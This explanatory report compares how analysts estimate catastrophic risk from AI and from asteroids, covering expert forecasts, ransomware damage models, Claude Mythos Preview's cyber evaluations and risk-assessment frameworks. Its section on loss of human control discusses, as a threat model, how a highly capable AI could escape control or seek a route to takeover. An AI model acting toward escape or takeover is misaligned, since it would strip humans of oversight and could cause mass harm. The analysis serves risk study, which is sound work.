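
Asking the same people several questions gives the clearest evidence on definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed a standing panel of AI experts between 19 May and 10 June 2026. It asked for the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. In the survey's slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, while in the rapid scenario it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

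| Median expert forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Moving the date from 2030 to 2100 raises the rapid-progress figure tenfold. The definition of catastrophe matters even more. The same experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. A newspaper could accurately report that experts put the chance of an AI disaster by mid-century at 62%, 5% or 1%.

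The Delphi study's threshold lies between these definitions. A loss on the scale of Hurricane Katrina, which Carlsmith puts at about $160 billion in 2021 dollars, would count as catastrophic in the study. An asteroid catastrophe is usually defined as one that kills a quarter of humanity, and in the tournament a catastrophe had to kill about 800 million people. The difference in thresholds largely explains why the Delphi experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, while the tournament's medians for that year were between 0.01% and 0.35%.

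Changing the definition of catastrophe can make a disagreement nearly disappear. After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views. The worried group gave AI a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, about 170 times the skeptics' 0.12%. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the groups were much closer, at 40% and 30%, on a broader set of harms over the next thousand years: extinction, a major fall in population, or very low well-being. Much of their dispute was about how soon the worst would happen and what form it would take.

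Readers also need to know exactly what respondents were estimating. *Introducing LEAP*, an early report on the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, presented one result as the probability of an event, although the panelists had been predicting how other panelists would answer. The institute later corrected the report.

### How averaging changes the answer

Suppose three experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 2% and 40%. The arithmetic mean adds the three figures and divides by three, which gives 14%. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the cube root:

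(0.001 × 0.02 × 0.4)^(1/3) = 0.02, or 2%

The same three opinions therefore give an average of 14% or 2%. The methods also react differently when one expert changes their mind:

| Estimates | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 2%, 40% | 14.0% | 2% | 2.0% |
| 0.1%, 2%, 80% | 27.4% | 2% | 2.5% |
| 0.001%, 2%, 40% | 14.0% | 2% | 0.4% |

When three experts' estimates are combined, the highest dominates the arithmetic mean. A very low estimate can sharply lower the geometric mean, and a single estimate of zero makes it zero. The median is the middle estimate, so it ignores how extreme the other two are.

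The right way to combine the experts' probabilities depends on why they disagree. If one of the three is right and nobody knows which, each deserves a weight of one-third, and the arithmetic mean is the correct probability. If all three are making rough estimates of the same quantity, each wrong by some multiple, the geometric mean is the better guess. With AI, it is hard to tell which is the case. The choice of method still affects published results, because Saeri and colleagues report means, while the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians.

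### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these probabilities are too unreliable for public policy. They don't object to forecasting as research or to companies using it privately. But they think a government that restricts what people may do, for example by banning the open release of AI models, owes those people a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a probability alone isn't one, no matter how many experts agree on it.

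They consider three ways a forecaster might defend a probability. One is induction from past cases, which fails because AI extinction has no suitable reference class. They concede that suitability is a matter of degree, since even an insurer has to choose which drivers to compare, but they think that choice changes a car-accident estimate by only perhaps 20%.

Another source of probabilities is deduction from a reliable theory, which Narayanan and Kapoor say is possible for asteroid impacts but not for AI. Physics connects an asteroid's size to its energy, and scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to rare large ones. With AI, the unknowns are technological progress and government, for which no comparable theory exists. Some researchers have used the number of calculations a brain performs to estimate when human-level AI will arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions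 behind these estimates far weaker than those behind asteroid models, and note that the estimates do not address loss of control.

The remaining source is personal judgement, which a forecaster might defend with a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI catastrophe, and that ordinary scoring rules barely penalize forecasters who exaggerate rare risks. They imagine two forecasters answering questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same, except for giving 1% when the true probability is lower. It would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another.

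They also suspect that the estimates tend to be too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Some scoring rules also impose an infinite penalty on forecasters who assign zero probability to an event that then happens, which gives unsure forecasters a reason to choose a higher figure. Overestimates matter because policymakers may multiply the probability by billions of lives. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives, enough to justify almost any restriction. At 0.01%, the expected loss is 800,000.

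### The case for using them

Forecasters who disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor reply that everyone in the debate already relies on probabilities, though some don't state them. Calling a risk "negligible" is an estimate, but one reader may take the word to mean one in a hundred and another one in a million, and they may not notice that they disagree unless someone states a number.

Explicit numbers can also expose a contradiction that phrases like "very unlikely" and "more worrying" could hide. A skeptic might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 in a million and the chance of a crippling AI cyberattack at 1%, but say that after such an attack they would raise the chance of catastrophe to 1 in 1,000. These figures can't all be right, because a 1% chance of the attack times 1 in 1,000 is 1 in 100,000, which is already ten times the skeptic's estimate for catastrophe from all causes.

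The defenders add that forecasts are useful for unusual events because people can update them in public. On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February, though commentators were still writing on 9 February that it would not. Published forecasts also put reputations at stake. If the pace of AI progress repeatedly surprises someone, others can give less weight to that person's next prediction.

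### Testing both sides

The asteroid comparison only partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. They are right that the frequency of large impacts has a firm basis, although it comes mainly from counting large asteroids and lunar craters. Extrapolating from small impacts would be riskier, since estimates for 10-meter objects differ by a factor of ten or more. But they also write that scientists can estimate the threshold for a global catastrophe from nuclear tests and a few physical assumptions. Nuclear tests help scientists estimate the effects of blast and dust, but not how many people would starve, which the standard estimate assumed. That assumption fails the standard Narayanan and Kapoor apply to AI.

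Their scoring example is weaker than it seems because only 1% of its imaginary questions concern rare events. Suppose two forecasters answer 300 questions about independent events, each with a true chance of 1 in 10,000. One forecaster gives that figure every time, and the other always says 1%. If 1% were right, there would be a 95% chance of at least one event happening. If none happens, it is fairly clear that the second forecaster exaggerated the risk. Scoring can therefore detect this error when there are hundreds of separate rare events to forecast. For AI catastrophe, it is hard to find hundreds of events similar enough to count, which is the reference-class problem again.

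Uncertainty also affects both sides of the policy argument. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and a reader of their essay asked how they could know that if such risks are so hard to estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave aside reasons forecasters might underestimate the danger, because they think those who want restrictions carry the burden of proof. Someone could argue instead that the developers of a dangerous technology should carry it.

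The defenders' claim about accountability got a partial test in September 2025, when the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 of 172 tournament questions that had known answers. AI had progressed faster than most participants expected. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists had given it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. On four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the specialists.

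Narayanan and Kapoor advise anyone who must use estimates of AI catastrophe to prefer the superforecasters' lower ones, but that group's underestimates of AI progress count against this advice. The results so far do not show that the specialists were right about extinction, however. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and Forecasting Research Institute analysts found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy and their views on long-term risk.

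The group's median forecast was clearly more accurate than the typical participant's, which partly addresses Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt about averaging, at least for short-term questions. But it was no more accurate than simply extending existing trends, and a catastrophe would break from those trends.

New evidence may not resolve the disagreement soon either. The 22 participants in the later study looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds about AI risk. The two groups' estimates were about 20 percentage points apart, and participants expected one of the best events they found to narrow that gap by only about one point.

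Comparisons within one panel are more informative than its absolute figures. The experts surveyed in 2026 thought a catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely with rapid AI progress as with slow progress. That ratio would be the same if every expert had exaggerated both figures threefold, so it doesn't depend on knowing whether the true risk is 10% or 1%. It could still be wrong if the experts share a mistaken belief about how the speed of progress affects risk.

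## How far can the harm from an AI system be modelled?

In surveys and forecasting tournaments, people judge a whole catastrophe at once. A consequence model would work through it step by step, as PAIR does from an asteroid's size to the number of people affected. Analysts have modelled the early steps for the misuse of AI, mainly for cyberattacks, which *Scalable Delphi* (2026) counts among the most developed areas of AI risk modelling. They have mostly not modelled how harm would spread from the first victims to society as a whole.

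### From test scores to harm

AI companies mostly manage dangerous capabilities by testing a model and adding safeguards if it scores above a threshold. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, an online post that argues for numerical models, objects that these thresholds concern the hazard rather than the harm. A company that never estimates the harm cannot tell whether its safeguards have reduced it enough.

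Getting from the hazard to the harm takes eight links. For cyberattacks, the evidence comes from very different places:

| Link | What it covers | Usual basis |
|---|---|---|
| Measured capability | What the AI system can do in tests | Test data |
| Access | How many attackers can use it without restrictions | Assumed to be all of them |
| Attempts | Number of attackers, times attacks per attacker | Patchy records and expert judgement |
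| Uplift | How much AI raises the other quantities, compared with existing tools | Expert judgement |
| Success rate | Share of attacks that work | Patchy records and expert judgement |
| Direct damage | Cost to the victims | Surveys and industry reports |
| Spread through society | Harm to people who depend on the victims | Usually left out |
| Response | What defenders and governments do to limit the harm | Usually left out |

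Uplift is the hardest of the first six to measure. Researchers can repeat a test of an AI system, but they cannot ask criminals to attack real companies with and without the system's help, so they use expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting specialists' estimates.

### A ransomware model from input to output

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks, built at SaferAI, an organization that works on AI risk management. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the general approach. One of the nine models covers ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand money to release it. In this model, the attackers are skilled groups of about ten people, and the victims are companies with 75 to 250 employees.

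The calculation starts with a baseline in which AI gives the attackers no real help:

Annual damage = groups × attacks per group × chance of success × damage per success

= 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million

An attack succeeds only if every step works, so its chance of success is itself the product of the chances for each step. The damage figure relies largely on surveys of companies. Recovery costs about $650,000, and about 30% of victims pay a ransom averaging $550,000, which adds an average of $165,000 per attack.

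Murray and colleagues checked the baseline against the world total for ransom payments. The ten groups in their model, about 100 people, would collect roughly $20 million a year in ransoms. If all of the estimated 3,000 people in this trade collected at the same rate, the total would be $600 million, not far from the $813 million that the data company Chainalysis reported for 2024. The check is useful, but it covers only ransoms, which make up a fifth of the modeled damage.

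To include the effect of AI, the team used two sets of test tasks, Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses flaws from real software. Estimators judged what each input would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve a given task. A computer then drew values from the estimators' ranges 100,000 times and combined them. The AI columns give the most likely value, with the 5th to 95th percentile range in brackets.

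| | Without AI | With the best AI of late 2025 | With AI that solves both sets of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attacks per group per year | 200 | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 1.6% (0.4–15%) | 4.4% (1.3–18%) |
| Recovery cost per success | $0.65m | $0.70m ($0.28m–$1.8m) | $0.76m ($0.38m–$1.5m) |
| Annual damage | $102m | $103m ($9m–$1.75bn) | $196m ($30m–$2.9bn) |

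The columns can't be compared directly because they contain different statistics. The baseline multiplies best guesses, while the AI columns give the peaks of lopsided distributions, and multiplying the peaks of several distributions can give a number far from the peak of their product. As a result, the AI of late 2025 wrongly appears to add only $1 million a year in the bottom row, and to make attacks less likely to succeed.

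The baseline multiplies the most likely values of all inputs and steps. The same method gives an 11% chance of success and about $260 million in damage with late-2025 AI, and about $590 million in damage with AI that solves both sets of tasks. Murray and colleagues consider this shortcut statistically unsound and compare the averages of the simulated distributions, which also rise. A reader could therefore conclude from the same model that AI changes almost nothing or that it multiplies the damage by two and a half.

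The ranges are also much wider than the differences between the columns. With late-2025 AI, the top of the range is about 200 times the bottom, while moving to more capable AI less than doubles the most likely value. The worst 5% of simulated cases add at least $87 million to the average. These figures may still understate the damage from rare disasters, because the experts estimated typical damage and Murray and colleagues did not model extreme events separately.

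### Human and simulated experts

Most of the AI estimates came from simulated experts. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. For the ransomware model alone, each had to give 50 estimates (ten inputs at five levels of AI capability) and then revise them after a discussion. The team could not repeat this for all nine models, so it had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five different specialists. The AI columns in the table come from these simulated answers.

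Human and simulated experts both made estimates for the ransomware model, so their results can be compared. For probabilities, the simulated estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average. For quantities without an upper limit, such as the number of groups, they were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, and the human experts' estimates implied much larger increases in total damage, in some cases more than ten times as large. The AI columns may therefore be far too low.

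The simulated experts also made logical errors. They sometimes estimated less uplift from an AI system that could solve a harder task, even though they had been told in the prompt that it could solve the easier ones too. In two of the nine scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, expected damage fell when attackers used late-2025 AI. The simulated experts argued that unreliable tools would hinder skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off the expensive cases and lowered the average. One human expert made a similar mistake, giving an estimate three times lower than the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account.

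Specialists disagree about whether simulated experts are acceptable. Some participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* worried that nobody had validated the method, but there was also a strong desire to test it, because few people know both AI and the field where it could cause harm.

A critic in the discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* questioned whether to use test tasks at all, and preferred to describe the AI system to experts and ask them directly how likely an attacker would be to succeed with it. A defender of the models acknowledged that some experts had found a task irrelevant to the attack step they were estimating, and said the team was adding other evidence, such as tests on simulated networks and records of real incidents. With either method, the uplift remains a judgement, because no data yet link test scores to the success of real attacks.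 Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, four months after SaferAI published its risk models, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. It solved nearly all of Cybench, which had been part of SaferAI's hypothetical future. Anthropic considered the model dangerous enough to limit access at first to selected organizations, which used it to secure their software in a program called Project Glasswing.

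An attacker has to find a weakness in a program and then build an exploit to take advantage of it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) considers the two skills separately. The review's index combines about 15 tests, most of which measure exploit building. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

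The evidence on finding weaknesses is less clear. At 21 notable organizations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the organizations were also searching much harder. If a company spends ten times as much and finds 3.6 times as many flaws, the increase alone does not show that its new model is better. A fair test would give the old and new models the same budget.

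The developers of curl, which is heavily audited software, had reportedly already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview probably improves on them mainly by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter. Those improvements could still save people a lot of work.

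A lead of seven months measures the first link in the chain, but not how many more attacks would succeed. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. But Tom Quinn writes on the website DIGIT that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. The success rate against real companies is therefore still unknown.

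Estimates of the damage vary even more. In *5 Takes on Mythos*, Fox describes a debate in which some people thought such a model could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage and others called it overhyped. People can disagree this much even when they agree on every test result, because the tests don't cover who would have access to the model, how often they would try to cause harm with it, or how others would respond.

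Defenders could even reverse the effect by using the same skill as attackers. The organizations in Project Glasswing were looking for flaws in order to fix them, which can leave fewer weaknesses to attack. Whether successful attacks increase depends partly on who gets access first and how quickly companies install patches. Epoch AI expects that if such capabilities became widely available, companies would need to patch flaws much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks.

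### From company losses to social damage

SaferAI's baseline implies 128 successful ransomware attacks a year, with $102 million in direct damage. If the attacks are spread over the year and across industries, most of the victims' customers can go elsewhere for a few days. If all the victims supply hospitals and are attacked in the same week, patients may go without treatment, but the direct damage is the same, and so is the result of the model's formula.

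To estimate the damage to society, analysts would need to know at least:

- how many victims a single flaw could expose at the same time;
- which services depend on those victims, and how long they could manage without them;
- how quickly defenders would contain the attack and restore service;
- how many people would be injured or die, as well as the cost in money;
- how often attackers would use methods outside the nine scenarios, including new ones.

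Some of the harm from an AI system can be modelled. One of SaferAI's scenarios is an attack on a large American electricity company that cuts off about a million customers. Engineers could combine a map of the grid with records of earlier blackouts to estimate how long the outage would last and which hospitals would lose power. The behavior of people who are trying to cause harm is more difficult to model, because an attacker, unlike a storm, might wait for the repair crews to finish and then strike again.

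### Probabilistic risk assessment

Nuclear and aerospace engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to trace chains of failures from a broken part to an accident. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to harm that spreads through society. They point out that an AI model, unlike a power system, does not divide into parts with known failure rates, and that its behavior can change with further training. They therefore use broad bands for severity and likelihood.

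Assessors work through a list of an AI system's abilities, areas of knowledge and connections to the outside world, along with the parts of society it could affect. For each one they write scenarios that lead from the system to a harm. They consider what could go wrong if the system does something harmful very well, and what could go wrong if it fails at something useful. They then give each scenario one of six severity levels:

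| Level | Deaths (at least) | Damage (at least) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2. Tragic | 20 | $200 million | A plane crash |
| 3. Severe | 700 | $7 billion | Hurricane Katrina |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | The Iraq War |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | The Second World War |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | A third world war |

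The $40 billion at level 4 is probably a misprint for $400 billion, since the dollar figure at every other level up to 5 works out to $10 million per death. At level 6 it drops to $800,000 per death.

Each boundary between levels is the previous boundary multiplied by the next number in the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. The first boundary is 21 deaths, the second is 21 × 34 = 714, and the third is 714 × 55 = 39,270. Wisakanto and colleagues chose this progression because harm from AI can jump from one scale to another as it spreads, and because the steps are practical to use. The scale measures the size of a harm and contains no evidence about how often a small harm grows into a large one. Its top level also covers everything from 500 million deaths to extinction.

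Assessors can choose a level using records of similar events, simulations, the number of people who use the system, or expert judgement. They estimate the likelihood step by step, as Carlsmith did. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that an AI system has a dangerous capability, a 10% chance that someone then misuses it, and a 4% chance that the misuse leads to a level 4 harm. The product is 0.2%, which falls in the band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Any value between 2% and 20% for the last step would have led to the same band, so the assessors do not need a precise estimate for it.

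A test can provide evidence about a single step towards harm. For example, if testers get past a safety filter in 30% of their attempts, assessors can treat that as partial evidence of how often an attacker would succeed, depending on how realistic the test was. For the steps in which harm spreads through society, Wisakanto and colleagues expect structured expert judgement to be the most common method. They also list mechanisms that can alert an assessor to a route to harm, such as small harms that add up or many organizations relying on the same faulty system, but they give no rates for these mechanisms.

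Each combination of severity and likelihood has a risk level from 0 to 9. If several scenarios concern the same group of abilities, the final report shows only the highest level, so twenty scenarios at level 7 count the same as one. Assessors who still disagree after comparing their reasons also keep the highest estimate. Taking the highest value avoids hiding a grave risk in an average, but it pushes results upward, and a longer list of scenarios tends to produce a higher maximum.

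Wisakanto and colleagues accept this loss of precision and prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. They argue that, for a possible global catastrophe, the size of the stakes and a plausible route to it matter more than the exact probability. This is a good defense for deciding whether to pay attention to a risk at all, but a weaker one for choosing between safeguards, because a safeguard that halves a risk may leave it in the same tenfold band.

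### Mapping the steps without numbers

Researchers have to write down the steps that lead to harm before they can estimate the probability of each one. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) finds a lack of concrete accounts of how AI could get from its current abilities to threatening humanity. The paper maps pathways for six risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and geopolitical conflict. Each map has a hazard, an event, a consequence and a flowchart of an example scenario.

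In Chin's map of the risk from weapons, the hazard is an AI model with dangerous knowledge, the event is the release of the weapon's agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Like Barrett and Baum, Chin assigns no probabilities and uses such maps to find where a safeguard could interrupt the route from hazard to consequence.

A numerical estimate for biological misuse has much the same form as the one for ransomware:

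Expected deaths per year = groups that try × chance that each succeeds × deaths per successful attack

AI could increase the number of groups that attempt bioterrorism, their chance of success, or both. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* notes that AI systems are improving markedly on biology tests, but that what these results mean for society is unclear until someone converts them into a risk assessment. The report gives its author's low, middle and high estimates next to its reviewers' median estimates, which shows how uncertain the author is and how far the reviewers' views differ from the author's.

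Cyberattacks on companies happen every day, but biological attacks with many victims have been so rare that there is hardly a baseline to adjust. Epidemiologists have, however, long modeled how diseases spread and how vaccines or isolation slow them, so once an outbreak begins, analysts have better tools for following the harm through society than they do after a cyberattack.

### Loss of human control

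When someone misuses AI, that person chooses the target, and analysts can study similar people from the past. Loss of control has no earlier cases to study, and the AI system may adapt to each new defense. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists assessing this risk separately from assessing AI's downstream impact. In the discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, the defender of numerical models agreed with the critic that loss of control is very different from the nuclear accidents that engineers developed such models for.

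Many analyses of this risk assume the severity of the outcome instead of modelling it. The 2023 survey of AI researchers specified the severity in its question. Barrett and Baum's fault tree breaks down how a self-improving AI could escape control, but not what it would then do to people. Carlsmith used a single probability, 40%, to cover every step from a trillion dollars in damage to humanity's permanent loss of power. Wisakanto and colleagues give an AI system that disempowers humanity as an example of severity level 6, so an assessor who adopts that scenario does not have to estimate its severity.

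There is a serious argument for forecasting the outcome without modelling the steps that lead to it. A beginner playing chess against a strong computer program can predict that they will lose, but a detailed forecast of the game will probably be wrong, because the beginner could block any moves they foresaw. An AI system far better than people at strategy, science and persuasion would likewise look for a route to control that nobody had blocked. Any route an analyst describes may be improbable, but ruling it out leaves all the others. If the system did gain full control, the final loss would depend mainly on its goals, not on the route it had taken.

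The objection is that this argument assumes an answer to the most important question, how capable a system has to be. In chess, both sides start with equal pieces and know the rules, and the program has a long record of wins. But a large enough head start can outweigh any advantage in skill, and people start with control of the factories, the power stations and the computers on which an AI system runs. Defining the system as capable enough to overcome that head start assumes the conclusion.

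Assuming the outcome also leaves out every result between safety and total defeat, such as a system escaping control, doing great damage and then being stopped. In an analysis with only two outcomes, a safeguard that would limit the damage without preventing it appears to have no value.

Stipulating the outcome of a takeover attempt, rather than modelling it, is easiest to justify for a system that surpasses people at almost everything and already runs much of the economy, because a detailed model would add little. When the attempt might fail, stipulation is hardest to justify, and a developer would most want to know whether a safeguard is enough. Analysts would then need something like a vulnerability curve that gives the chance of a takeover at each level of capability and access. Tests in closed simulations could provide evidence for the lower part of the curve, but nobody could safely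 test the upper part.

### Gradual disruption

Social disruption from AI, unlike a sudden takeover, may not happen at any identifiable moment. Companies might, for example, replace more and more of their staff with AI over twenty years. Governments would then depend less on taxes from wages, and politicians would have less reason to listen to workers. Most people would eventually have little influence over how their society is run, even if each decision was sensible for the company that made it and no system malfunctioned.

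A slow process does not fit the definition of risk as a set of scenarios, each with a probability and a consequence. An analyst can estimate how often to expect a flood, because a flood either happens in a given year or does not. A slow process has no such frequency. It can speed up, slow down, stop halfway or reverse, and the harm depends on its whole course.

The loss is also hard to define because the analyst has to compare the outcome with a world without AI, which nobody can observe. Employment and trust in governments would change in that world too. AI also brings benefits, such as better medicine, but often not to the people it harms. Subtracting the benefits from the harms means deciding how much a cured disease counts against a weakened democracy. The ransomware model avoids most of these problems because a company's recovery costs clearly result from the attack.

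Effects can also feed back on their causes. Chin distinguishes linear routes to harm from non-linear ones, in which small failures interact and grow, as when a minor delay brings down a tightly planned supply chain. Chin also separates first-order effects, such as mass unemployment, from second-order effects, such as the political instability that follows. That instability could lead a government to restrict AI, which would slow job losses, or to automate more of its own work, which would speed them up. The probability of each step then depends on how people react to the steps before it.

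Even a framework that includes slow harms can miss their total. Wisakanto and colleagues measure severity partly by the number of people out of work for a year or more, with level 3 starting at 200,000 and level 4 at 12 million. They suggest choosing a period for each assessment, such as one year or five. If AI permanently put another 300,000 people out of work every year, one-year assessments that counted only the new losses would each give level 3, even though the total would reach 12 million, the threshold for level 4, after 40 years.

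An analyst can treat a gradual harm, such as job loss, as an event by setting a threshold, for example 12 million lost jobs, and estimating the chance of crossing it by a certain date. This produces a probability and a loss. But much of the harm may come before the threshold is crossed or long after, and an analyst who sets the threshold at 6 million will report a different risk for the same future.

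## Which gaps do the two risks share, and which belong to AI alone?

For both asteroids and AI systems, analysts need to know how often the hazard arises, how intense it is, whom it can reach and how many of those people it harms. They also need to know how society responds, when the damage becomes worldwide and whether the survivors recover.

The table rates the best evidence for each answer. "Measured" means people have counted or observed the thing itself. "Modelled" means analysts calculate it from measurements, using a method they have checked against at least some real cases. "Assumed" means the answer comes from somebody's judgement or a definition. A link that analysts leave out also counts as assumed, because leaving it out treats its effect as zero.

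| Link | Asteroids | AI |
|---|---|---|
| How often the hazard arises | Measured: sky surveys and lunar craters | Assumed: expert judgement |
| Physical or technical intensity | Modelled: energy and blast, checked at Chelyabinsk | Measured in tests, assumed for real attacks |
| Exposure | Measured: population maps | Mostly assumed: for example, that every attacker has access |
| Vulnerability | Modelled for blast and heat, with assumed adjustments | Modelled for some cyberattacks, assumed for most other harms |
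| Social response | Assumed | Assumed |
| Worldwide threshold | Assumed: NASA's table, Chapman and Morrison's kill curve | Assumed: often part of the survey question |
| Recovery | Assumed | Assumed |

The ratings are coarse. Astronomers still disagree about how often 10-meter objects hit Earth, and epidemiologists could model the spread of an engineered disease much better than anyone could model a loss of control over AI.

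In one respect, an AI system's capability is easier to measure than an asteroid's energy. A laboratory can give a model the same test a thousand times, while astronomers may never learn the density of an asteroid that no spacecraft has visited. But once astronomers know the energy, they can use physics to estimate the blast fairly well. Researchers have no comparable law for predicting from a test score how many attacks will succeed.

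### RAND's assessment of both risks

Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) asked the same questions about six global risks, including asteroids and AI, in RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*. They drew on published research and wrote the report for two US government agencies that Congress had told to assess such risks.

On average, an asteroid about 30 meters wide, which could destroy a city, hits Earth roughly every 100 years. One about 300 meters wide, which could devastate a country, hits every 100,000 years, and one about 3 km wide, which could devastate the world, every 10 million. The National Academies' *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) includes graphs of impact rates and deaths. The rates are uncertain by about a factor of two. The number of deaths jumps at the threshold for global effects, but according to a note to the graph, this jump is an assumption.

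Willis and colleagues also showed the range of harm two fictional asteroids could cause. They concluded that the smaller one, about 60 meters wide and exploding near an American city, would probably kill tens of thousands of people. But their chart counts everyone affected, including the injured, so it does not support a death toll that high.

For AI, they gave no probability of their own. They called the likelihood of a catastrophe "deeply uncertain", meaning that analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, how the main forces interact, which probabilities to use or how to value the outcomes. They cited surveys in which AI researchers' median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2% in 2019 and 5% in 2022, but only as evidence of what researchers believed. They found little data or rigorous modelling on either the likelihood or the consequences.

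They marked response and recovery as "not applicable" to AI, because the possible routes to a catastrophe were too poorly defined to plan for the aftermath. That goes too far, since their own list of measures against nuclear war includes stockpiles of food and medicine, which would also help after an AI catastrophe that broke supply chains, whatever caused it.

Willis and colleagues had two reasons for not making probabilities the main result for any of the six hazards. For some hazards, the evidence was so thin that they would have had little confidence in the numbers even after structured interviews with experts. The hazards also arise in such different ways that ranking them by probability "would submerge more information than it would reveal". They preferred to describe the steps by which each catastrophe could unfold, which shows how much of the process researchers understand and where.

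The AI chapter still contains a judgement about probability. Willis and colleagues found no compelling evidence that AI could take control from humanity within 30 years. They warn elsewhere in the report that low confidence is not the same as low probability, though readers may take the finding as a low estimate. The judgement also dates from early 2024, and AI systems have become far more capable since, while the asteroid rates in the same report are still as usable as they were then.

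### Gaps that both risks share

Willis and colleagues drew one diagram for all six hazards, leading from the event through catastrophe, collapse or extinction to possible recovery. They had high confidence in only two steps, both nearly true by definition: people recover from events that are not catastrophic, and an extinct species does not come back. They had medium confidence in their understanding of recovery from catastrophes, because there are some historical examples. They had low confidence in everything else, including whether an event would cause civilization to collapse.

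Asteroids and AI share this gap because both would act on the same societies. Dust from an impact would ruin harvests but leave most ports, banks and power stations intact, while a large cyberattack could stop the ports and banks without harming crops. In either case, whether people ate would depend on the same governments, exporters and truck drivers.

Nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause, shows how long such a gap can last. *Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Baum 2024) traces the research from 1983, when researchers using a simple climate model found that temperatures in the middle latitudes could fall by as much as 35°C. Later three-dimensional models lowered the estimate to about 10°C. An influential 1983 article also linked the cooling to ruined harvests, but its source was a private communication with two people. Researchers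 have since modeled the effects on crops in detail, though mostly for smaller wars. Hardly anyone has studied the economic and political effects.

In forty years, researchers greatly improved their understanding of the physics, made progress on farming, and barely started studying institutions. Asteroid research has followed the same order. Baum observes that scientists are often drawn to whatever is easiest to characterize, even when something more obscure matters more.

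The point at which collapse begins is just as uncertain. RAND's summary links global devastation to asteroids about 3 km wide, but its asteroid chapter allows for some global effects from objects only 140 meters wide and catastrophic economic disruption from about 1 km. At the rates given earlier, kilometer-sized asteroids hit about 16 times as often as 3 km ones, so the choice of threshold greatly affects the estimated risk. AI has no comparable physical measure, so analysts set the threshold as a number of deaths or a monetary loss, and nobody knows whether a civilization would survive losses of that size.

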